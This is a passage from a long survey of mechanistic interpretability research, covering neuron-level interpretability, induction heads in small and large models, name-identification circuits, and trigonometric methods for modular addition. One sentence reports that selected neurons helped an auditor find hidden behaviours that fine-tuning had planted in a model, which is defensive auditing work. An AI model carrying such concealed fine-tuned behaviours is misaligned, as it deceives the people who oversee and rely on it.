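The contrast between 1.7% and 90% overstates the change, because the two figures come from different models and tools and measure different things. The older one measured whether an explanation was good enough, and the newer one measures whether a pole's activations have a common theme. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on a single score.

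### Testing the neurons of a large model

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The model has 35 billion parameters and is a mixture of experts, which means that its MLP layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts on every token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. This matters for Cammarata's estimate because it gives a reason to ignore weak activations, which make neurons look muddled. A neuron has most of its influence when its activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range.

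Tigges and colleagues then traced what activates each neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output, and grouped the results into modes. Most neurons have a single mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, mainly concerns Colorado and only rarely tornadoes. They accept that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a separate model had to use it:

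- It could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When its guesses at the strong activations replaced the real ones, they undid 73% of the damage that was possible to undo after deleting the neuron.
- It could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% comes from an easy test, since even a description as vague as "American places" would often be enough to tell the Colorado neuron's text from random text. The 73% is stronger evidence, because a wrong or vague description would give the wrong values at particular tokens, and the test measures how those values affect the model's predictions.

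Independent work supports part of this. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison, the transcoder features that best matched the original layers were near-copies of single neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

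One of their examples shows why people can disagree about what a "job" is. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the prediction for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated jobs if judged by the texts that activate it, but only one if judged by its output. An automatic description based on the activating texts didn't mention that single job. For a reader of programs, the output is arguably the better guide, because it is all that later layers receive from the neuron.

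### How many neurons a prediction needs

Even if neurons have clear meanings, a reader still has to know how many of them to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, LessWrong, 2026) repeated the removal experiment on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons per token each model must keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
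|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the total number of neurons grows faster than the share shrinks, so larger models still have more neurons to follow.

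The Goodfire figure of 7.8% also excludes the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With the shared expert's neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%.

The router may also account for some of the neurons' apparent selectivity, since a neuron that receives only certain tokens will look selective whatever it computes. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The same may not be true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

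Most neurons may still have one main job, a claim inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But an account of a single prediction that lists 286,000 neurons is no more readable than a weight table, however good the labels are. That figure covers everything the model does on a token, and one narrow behaviour should involve far fewer neurons. According to inneratom-ai, researchers at Transluce showed in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be sparse and faithful.

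Readable neurons wouldn't remove interference weights either. Neurons in different layers connect through a residual stream that many others share, so some of the connections between well-labelled neurons would still be stray, like the one from "IN" to "utions".

### What the critics dispute

Cammarata's essay drew wide attention, and one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year, but several established researchers disagreed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the 2021 framework, finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes much overall. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

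Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be reasonable because they refer to different kinds of understanding. Cammarata asks whether a person can say what a neuron is for. ARC asks whether someone can derive a model's performance from its weights, and by that standard even a network with 432 parameters is only partly understood. A label such as "Colorado" names a variable, but a program or one of ARC's estimates would also require a precise account of how the model computes that variable from others.

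Cammarata has since said that some people took his claims too far and that he isn't offering a full solution. He also said it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter, a question that is important for his case. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented related concepts, so the fact was spread out but still interpretable.

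Results on open models and ordinary text also may not apply where they are most needed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work but notes that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to commercial models with secret architectures, though some of it probably does. testingthewaters also notes that Elhage and colleagues wanted to anticipate problems nobody had yet seen. A loss averaged over ordinary text is little help with this, because a weak activation that is unnecessary for nearly all of that text could still matter on a rare and dangerous prompt.

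Neurons already have some practical uses, even without a complete explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons by what activates them and what they add, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had put into a model.

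## Looking for induction heads in larger models

Researchers can test whether a model contains a particular mechanism without explaining the whole model. The best-tested candidate is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. Elhage and colleagues could check for induction heads in the weights of a two-layer model. In a model with dozens of layers and MLPs, researchers mostly have to rely on how the heads behave and on the effects of removing them.

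### The search procedure

The search starts with a repeated sequence of random tokens, much like the 2021 test. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes, in the second copy, to the token just after the current token's first occurrence. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives it for a sequence of N tokens as

score = 1/(N − 1) · Σ A(i, i − N + 1)

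where A(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j, and i runs from N + 1 to 2N − 1. In "A B C D A B C D", the second B is at position 6, so an induction head should attend to position 3, which holds the first C.

*What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) used 16 sequences of 128 tokens, for which the score expected by chance is about 0.008, and counted every head that scored above 0.3 as an induction head. Other studies take the five best heads or the top 2%, so the number of induction heads can't be compared directly between studies.

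The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends but not how it affects the output, which is the other half of the mechanism. A second test is needed to check whether the head raises the logit of the token it attends to, because some heads in large models have high prefix-matching scores but reduce that logit. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which looks for the training examples that promote induction heads, found these examples less reliably with a score based on attention alone than with one that also covered the head's output.

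The next step is ablation, in which the researcher removes the best-scoring heads and measures how much worse the model gets at continuing the repetition. Removing any heads does some damage, and some layers matter more than others, so the fairest comparison is with removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

The last step is to look for the previous-token heads that should supply the induction heads with their keys. These are easy to find because they attend to the preceding position. If the larger model uses the same mechanism as the small ones, removing these heads should stop induction even though the induction heads are intact. Studies often skip this step, but a high score alone doesn't show which mechanism a model uses. GPT-2, for example, shows signs of using the alternative mechanism, which relies on position vectors.

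### The first large test

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic searched 34 models for induction heads. Some were small models of one to six layers, with and without MLPs, and others were standard transformers with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They found induction heads in every model with more than one layer.

They also proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. With a difference of 0.4 nats, the probability a model gives the right token is typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads appeared in the same short period, and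 the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

Two events can coincide without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction easier. In the modified models, each key is a learned mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's:

k′_j = a k_j + (1 − a) k_(j−1)

This change does the job of a previous-token head, so a single layer should be enough for induction. One-layer models with the change did go through the jump, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual.

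Removing heads one at a time in the small models showed that nearly all the in-context learning in the attention-only ones came from induction heads. These ablations were not run on the full-scale models, where the computation needed to test every head grows faster than the model does.

For the largest models, Olsson and colleagues relied on examples. When a sentence is repeated in another language, one head in the 13-billion-parameter model attends to the word in the earlier version whose translation should come next. Another head works on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It gives about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. Both heads also pass the test on random tokens, although the translation head has a copying score of only 0.20,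 against 0.89 for a head that copies literally. Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads match and copy abstract features as simpler heads match and copy tokens, but they couldn't trace this through the MLP layers.

The remaining arguments were that the known mechanism should help with any text that repeats itself, and that all the measurements looked similar from the smallest models to the largest. The researchers rated their own evidence as follows.

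| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The "medium" rating in the bottom right corner of the table looks generous. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots of each large model over the course of training, so changes that appear to coincide are weaker evidence there. They also offered a serious rival explanation, that models may learn to combine heads across layers in general at this point. Induction heads would then be one of many results of that ability, and larger models have room for more of the other results.

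### The same pattern in other models

Later studies leave little doubt that the heads recur. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) tested eight small open models, and the best head in each had a prefix-matching score between 0.87 and 0.98. OPT-66B, with 66 billion parameters, appears to be the largest model in which researchers have scored every head for prefix matching and copying, and a small set of its heads did well on both. Induction heads also appear when models process speech. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) studied a model of speech and text and found that 25 of the 50 best prefix-matching heads for speech were also among the 50 best for text.

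High scores don't show that the model needs the heads. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested this with 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens in which a random pair "A B" occurs once and a second "A" comes at the end. Xu then removed every head whose attention to the right position was at least 50 times what it would be if spread evenly. (In the smallest model, Xu chose the six heads by another method, and only three of them were induction heads.)

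| Model | Heads in total | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type, 124 million parameters | 144 | 6 | 16.1% | 0.85% | 10.6% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE, 7 billion parameters, 1 billion active | 256 | 4 | 4.80% | 0% | 1.30% |

In Pythia 410M, it took 11 heads to bring accuracy from 3.7% to zero. The circuits therefore had between 3 and 11 heads, and their size didn't grow with the model over this range. The number of heads depends on the threshold. In Pythia 1B, lowering it from 50 to 10 raises the number from 3 to 11, and accuracy reaches zero only at the lower threshold.

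Xu also removed the eight or nine previous-token heads in each of the three larger models. Induction accuracy fell to zero in the Pythia and OLMo models and to 0.3% in OLMoE. The small-model mechanism predicts this result, which is the most direct sign that the mechanism operates in models of this size.

These results should be read with some caution because the models seldom got the task right even before the ablation. OLMo 1B answered 20 of the 2,000 sequences correctly before it and one after. The controls are also unreliable. When Xu repeated one of them in Pythia 1B with different sets of 11 random heads, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 36%, compared with 4.05% for the intact model. The control figures for the previous-token heads are identical to those for the induction heads, although the two groups differ in size and layer, so the previous-token test may not have had its own control.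 A check on ordinary web text is reassuring. Where the next token had appeared earlier in the text, removing OLMoE's four induction heads lowered accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads did.

### How much one head matters

Other ablations have shown much more redundancy. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much better models predict a block of random tokens when it is repeated, then removed each model's five best induction heads. This eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the improvement. The effect was smallest in GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium, where other heads made up for nearly all of the loss.

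This doesn't necessarily contradict Xu's small circuits. Xu removed all heads above a threshold, not a fixed number, and gave the models only one earlier pair to match. When a whole block repeats, a head can match several tokens in a row, so weaker or less specialised heads can probably manage too. Saldaña Ulloa also found GPT-2 models hard to damage. Removing the best head clearly hurt copying in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but had a weak or statistically unclear effect in the GPT-2 family. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports a related difference between two Pythia models. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads grew stronger at induction as others weakened, while in the 14-million-parameter model the heads mostly changed together.

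MLP layers, which the original account leaves out, also matter. Saldaña Ulloa found that removing the MLP in the same layer as the best induction head reduced copying at least as much as removing the head. In Pythia 70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. An MLP layer is far larger than one head and does many other things, so this doesn't mean that the MLP does the matching.

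Fittschen and colleagues traced one such dependence in a 127-million-parameter model. When they set the output of its first MLP layer to zero, a previous-token head's score fell from 0.99 to 0.03 and an induction head's from 0.70 to 0.03. When they replaced the output with its average, both heads kept working, with scores of 1.00 and 0.80. The heads needed a constant vector from the MLP, which the previous-token head can use to attend by position regardless of content. Setting the output to zero, without the second test, would have made the MLP look like part of the matching.

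### Transplanting the circuit

Fittschen and colleagues also did the opposite and installed the circuit in a model that didn't have it. They trained a model on 100 million words of English, then discarded its embeddings, unembedding and tokenizer, and trained what was left on 30 million words of new text. The loss was about 0.22 nats lower than when training started from random weights.

To see where the advantage came from, the researchers copied only the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into an otherwise random model. This kept 79% of the advantage, compared with 37% when they copied the first layer and six random heads. A circuit they wrote by hand, using measurements from the trained model but none of its weights, gave the whole advantage. If people can build a working mechanism from its description, as they also did with the curve neurons in InceptionV1,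 the description is unlikely to be wrong in any important way.

The advantage shrank once the randomly initialised model formed its own induction heads, after 15 to 30 million words. Fittschen and colleagues trained the same initial layers three times, with different embeddings, tokenizers and orders of the text, and no two runs had an induction head in the same position. Although the mechanism recurs from model to model, researchers have to locate it again each time.

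### Heads that take the context into account

The simple rule is ambiguous when a token has had more than one successor. If a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, an induction head at a later "San" has two places to attend to. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) studied this using blocks of random tokens, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", repeated in random order. After "c", the right prediction is "a" in the second block and "b" in the third, so the model has to work out which block it is in.

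They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and repeated the main results in four other models of up to about 3 billion. All of them learned to predict the sequences. Induction heads in early layers spread their attention over all the successors, while some in later layers learned over the course of the text to attend to the successor from the right kind of block. Removing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller Qwen models to chance performance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, so something else in it also contributes to its predictions. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

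The later heads depend on what Saanum and colleagues call context-matching heads. A simple classifier could use the output of such a head to tell, with over 90% accuracy, whether the current block was of the same type as the one before. One of these heads, in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, attends to the previous token, so it looks like the kind of head an induction head usually depends on. But when the researchers removed it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors of the current token, though it had almost lost the ability to pick the right one.

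The induction head presumably still got information about which token came before from other heads. The two-part mechanism is thus still present in these models as the core of a larger circuit, but a head that looks like a previous-token head may not do what its attention pattern suggests. Redwood Research had found something similar in a two-layer model, where the simple account missed the influence of nearby tokens.

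### Do induction heads explain few-shot learning?

"In-context learning" usually means few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. For example, it should continue "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". Olsson and colleagues knew of this meaning but chose to measure the difference in loss between two positions, because that doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. Their results hint that this difference doesn't track few-shot ability, since it was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters.

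Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with a rival explanation of in-context learning, function-vector heads, whose output represents the task itself. To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for the same task, such as naming capitals. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and replace the head's output with the average. If this makes the right answer more likely, the head was carrying information about the task.

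Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models, from Pythia 70M to Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction score and the function-vector score. But the scores are correlated, and a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than at least 90% of all heads. Removing the top induction heads therefore also removes some heads that do both. To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt ran a second test in which they removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, and removed function-vector heads but spared the top induction heads.

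In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it badly. For the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues had used, removing induction heads had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot learning, so studying only that model would have given a misleading picture of the large ones. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three more models. It also found that models which grow deeper during training, or run the same layers repeatedly, rely more on induction heads than an ordinary model does.

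Yin and Steinhardt's test is limited because the right answers never appear in its prompts, so literal copying could not have produced them. They also left intact the heads that rank high on both scores, so their result shows only that heads that do nothing but induction are dispensable. Matching earlier examples may still play a part in how the other heads work.

### Training without a reward for copying

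Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads through training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads began as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that learning induction makes it easier to learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

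Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested how strong this connection is by training two models with a billion parameters each. They trained one normally. For the other, they left out of the loss every token that completed a pair already seen in the text, 31.7% of all tokens, so copying did little to reduce the loss. After 5,000 steps, the normally trained model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time and the other model 13.3%. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying.

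The second model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its training showed no sudden change. Yet on 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. In some of these tasks, the right answer can happen to match an example's answer. When the researchers prevented this, the second model scored higher than the ordinary model, with 22.1% against 15.1%. Its function-vector heads had formed as usual. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

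This experiment is the strongest evidence against the broad claim of 2022, because it changes how the heads develop instead of removing them afterwards. The evidence is incomplete, since the second model still had some induction heads and the main comparison rests on one training run per condition. The experiment also shows that the sudden jump came from learning to copy. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the loss difference only at positions where copying can't help, the jump disappeared even in the ordinary model. Ordinary text repeats itself so often that learning to copy produces a large drop in loss.

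Training a model to copy more doesn't bring the expected benefit either. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed short repeated sequences of random tokens into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. Induction heads became more active, but few-shot performance hardly changed. On standard tests, the best 1-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 24.3, against 24.2 for the one trained on natural text alone. Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer still did more harm than removing random heads, especially in the models trained only on natural text. Some of that harm may have come from removing heads that also score high as function-vector heads. The added sequences seem to have spread induction over more heads without making the models depend on it more.

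## Two tasks explained in both small and large models

Induction heads recur in larger models, although each model combines them with other parts in its own way. A harder test is whether the full explanation of a task in a small model also explains how a large model does the same task. Researchers have studied two tasks closely enough in both small and large models to compare the explanations: choosing which of two people a sentence should name next, and adding two numbers.

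### Naming the right person

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 Small does it. On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

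They proposed that the model follows a three-step rule: find all the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. To find the heads that carry out this rule, they worked backwards from the logits. At each stage they replaced the signal from one head to the next with the signal from a sentence containing three unrelated names. If this reduced the right name's lead, they included the sending head in the circuit. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes.

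| Class | Where it acts | What it attends to | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | a signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Previous-token heads | "went" | first "John" | a record that "John" came before |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | the same signal as the duplicate-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | final "to" | second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
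| Name movers (3) | final "to" | "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers (2) | final "to" | "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers (8) | final "to" | varies | replace the name movers if someone removes them |

After the second "John", an induction head would normally favour "went", because that word followed the first "John". In this circuit, later heads instead use its output to locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads. Replacements that pointed to a different position did at least 88% as much damage as replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs. Replacements from sentences with other names in the same positions did less than 8% as much. So these early heads mostly convey the repeated name's position rather than its identity.

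### How much the circuit leaves out

When Wang and colleagues fixed all the other heads at their average outputs, the circuit kept 87% of the right name's lead. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well, so the 87% is weak evidence that the list of heads is complete.

They therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit contains everything that matters, both should get worse by the same amount. This held for random groups of heads and for whole classes. But a search for the most damaging groups found some that left the two leads 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original lead. These groups mixed heads from several classes and mostly had no obvious meaning, so they gave little hint of what the circuit was missing.

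Some of the gaps are known. Removing all three name movers reduced the lead by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They also didn't explain the MLP layers. The model can still do the task if any one MLP layer after the first is removed, but not if all of them are. Heads may also be too coarse a unit. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) found that heads such as the name movers combine several overlapping functions.

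The best evidence for the circuit is that researchers can use it to predict an error. If the model works by finding the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John hands something over. GPT-2 Small then assigned a higher probability to the wrong name in 23% of passages, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

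### The smallest circuit for the same task

Adhikari trained a one-layer attention-only model on a symbolic version of the task. The model needs just two heads, whose outputs add up so that the wrong name cancels out. It has no pointers, and no head acts on another.

Adhikari's two-layer model with one head per layer is somewhat closer to GPT-2. Its second head depends on the first mainly through its queries and values. Removing the first layer's output from the queries eliminated nearly all the model's accuracy, while removing it from the values lowered accuracy by 93 percentage points and from the keys by 27. GPT-2's circuit also relies on these two types of composition. Its S-inhibition heads receive the pointer through their values and act on the queries of the name movers.

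Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated than a task requires because the models have to learn many tasks at once. The difference in training supports this. The small model had only 60 possible inputs, with names always in the same three places, and every training step included all 60, so its perfect score doesn't show that its method would work for new names or other sentences. GPT-2 has to recognise when a name should come next in ordinary text, whatever the names are and wherever they appear.

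GPT-2's training also rewarded a lower loss on all text, not a small circuit for this task, and heads that detect repeated tokens help with much of that text. Reusing those heads for names requires no extra capacity, whereas two dedicated heads would take up capacity that other tasks could use. The smallest circuit shows how few components the task needs, but it is a poor guide to what a general language model has learned.

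### The same task in three larger models

If all large models learned the same complicated circuit, explaining one would still be enough. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested whether they do, using three models with about a billion active parameters each. All three gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on more than 99% of 500 prompts. Xu used attention patterns to look for four of the head types found in GPT-2, then removed one type at a time. The table shows how often the right name was the model's top prediction, and by how many percentage points each removal changed this.

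| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Without previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Without induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Without the top five name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Without the top five S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of head matters most in each model. (OLMoE's accuracy could rise because its top prediction was often not a name.) Xu concludes that the search procedure transfers between models but the circuit it finds does not. This agrees with the earlier finding that Pythia and GPT-2 models use different circuits for this task.

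The models may have more in common than the table suggests. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE left its accuracy unchanged but cut the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95, so heads that attend to the repeated name play a part in all three models. The small effect of removing Pythia's name movers is hard to interpret, because removing GPT-2's also has little effect, as other heads replace them. Removing Pythia's name movers and S-inhibition heads together lowered accuracy by 53 points and made the model slightly prefer the wrong name, so the late heads matter there too. Previous-token heads serve many purposes, so the 82-point fall from removing them may partly reflect general damage.

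Xu reports that GPT-2 Small can't do the task, ranking the right name above the other name only 57% of the time, but the original work by Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. Accuracy depends on the prompts and on whether the right name must be more likely than every other token or only the other name. But Xu and Wang and colleagues used similar sentences and compared only the two names, so neither factor explains the gap, and the 57% looks like the outlier. The results for the three larger models don't depend on that figure.

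### Adding numbers on a clock

The second task begins with modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four heads and 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The model first memorised these pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it also got nearly all the others right, so it had learned more than a look-up table.

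The network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the point

(cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/113

The attention and MLP layers combine two such points using the standard identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output matrices then compare the result with every possible answer c by computing

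cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

This last step only multiplies known values by fixed weights, so it needs no further nonlinearity. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

A single frequency isn't enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high. The network therefore uses five frequencies and adds up their scores. Take 100 + 50, which is 150, or 37 modulo 113. If all five count equally, the scores for the right answer and two wrong ones are:

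| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

At k = 14, the answer 45 is almost indistinguishable from 37, but k = 35 and k = 52 rule it out.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. A sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues edited the MLP layer's output to remove the ten directions that carry these frequencies, the network did worse than a uniform guess.

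### A second way to add on a circle

Other networks trained on modular addition also place numbers on a circle but combine them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the method above the Clock algorithm. They named the alternative the Pizza algorithm because it uses the inside of the circle.

On an ordinary clock face, take the pairs 12 + 1, 10 + 3 and 9 + 4, which all come to 1 o'clock. The point halfway between 12 and 1 lies in the direction of half past twelve, and so does the point halfway between 10 and 3. The point halfway between 9 and 4 lies on the opposite side of the centre, towards half past six. All three points are on one line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can average the two points and work out which line the average is nearest to. The score for an answer c is

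|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the Clock score. The first factor shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. It is 0.97 for 12 + 1 but 0.26 for 10 + 3, and it is zero for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, because their average is the centre of the clock. Networks make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. Zhong and colleagues found that one network answered 33% of inputs correctly when it used only one of its circles, 91% with three and 100% with six.

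On each of this network's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. Networks with weak attention therefore tend towards the Pizza.

Many networks did neither. In the experiments of Zhong and colleagues, 34% of one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in neat circles, compared with only 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others placed them along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers didn't analyse in detail. From these results, one couldn't assume that a model with dozens of layers would use circles. There is some evidence, though, that the method isn't limited to small transformers. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization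 in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating model trained to add pictures of numbers also combines periodic features using trigonometric identities.

### Circles in large language models

Ordinary addition isn't modular, but you can find the last digit of a sum by adding modulo 10. For example, 36 + 59 ends in 5 because 6 + 9 is 5 modulo 10. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for circles in three language models adding numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

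They found that each model's representation of a number is close to a combination of nine values, which are the number itself and its two coordinates on each of four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the representation a generalised helix. For 36 + 59, the angles on the circle of period 10 are 216° and 324°, which add up to 540°. This is the same as 180°, the position of 5. On the circle of period 100, the angles 129.6° and 212.4° add up to 342°, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers on this circle are only 3.6° apart, so a slightly inaccurate reading might give 94 or 96, but the circle of period 10, with steps of 36°, can determine the last digit. The line separates 95 from 195, which has the same position on both circles.

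To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted the right number's representation. This raised the logit of the right answer by up to 8.34 on average. Inserting the nine-value approximation instead raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the best nine dimensions chosen without assuming circles.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring both helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn that into logits. This resembles the Clock, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect the model uses the trigonometric identities there, but nobody has shown this. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama than in the other two models.

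### A bag of heuristics

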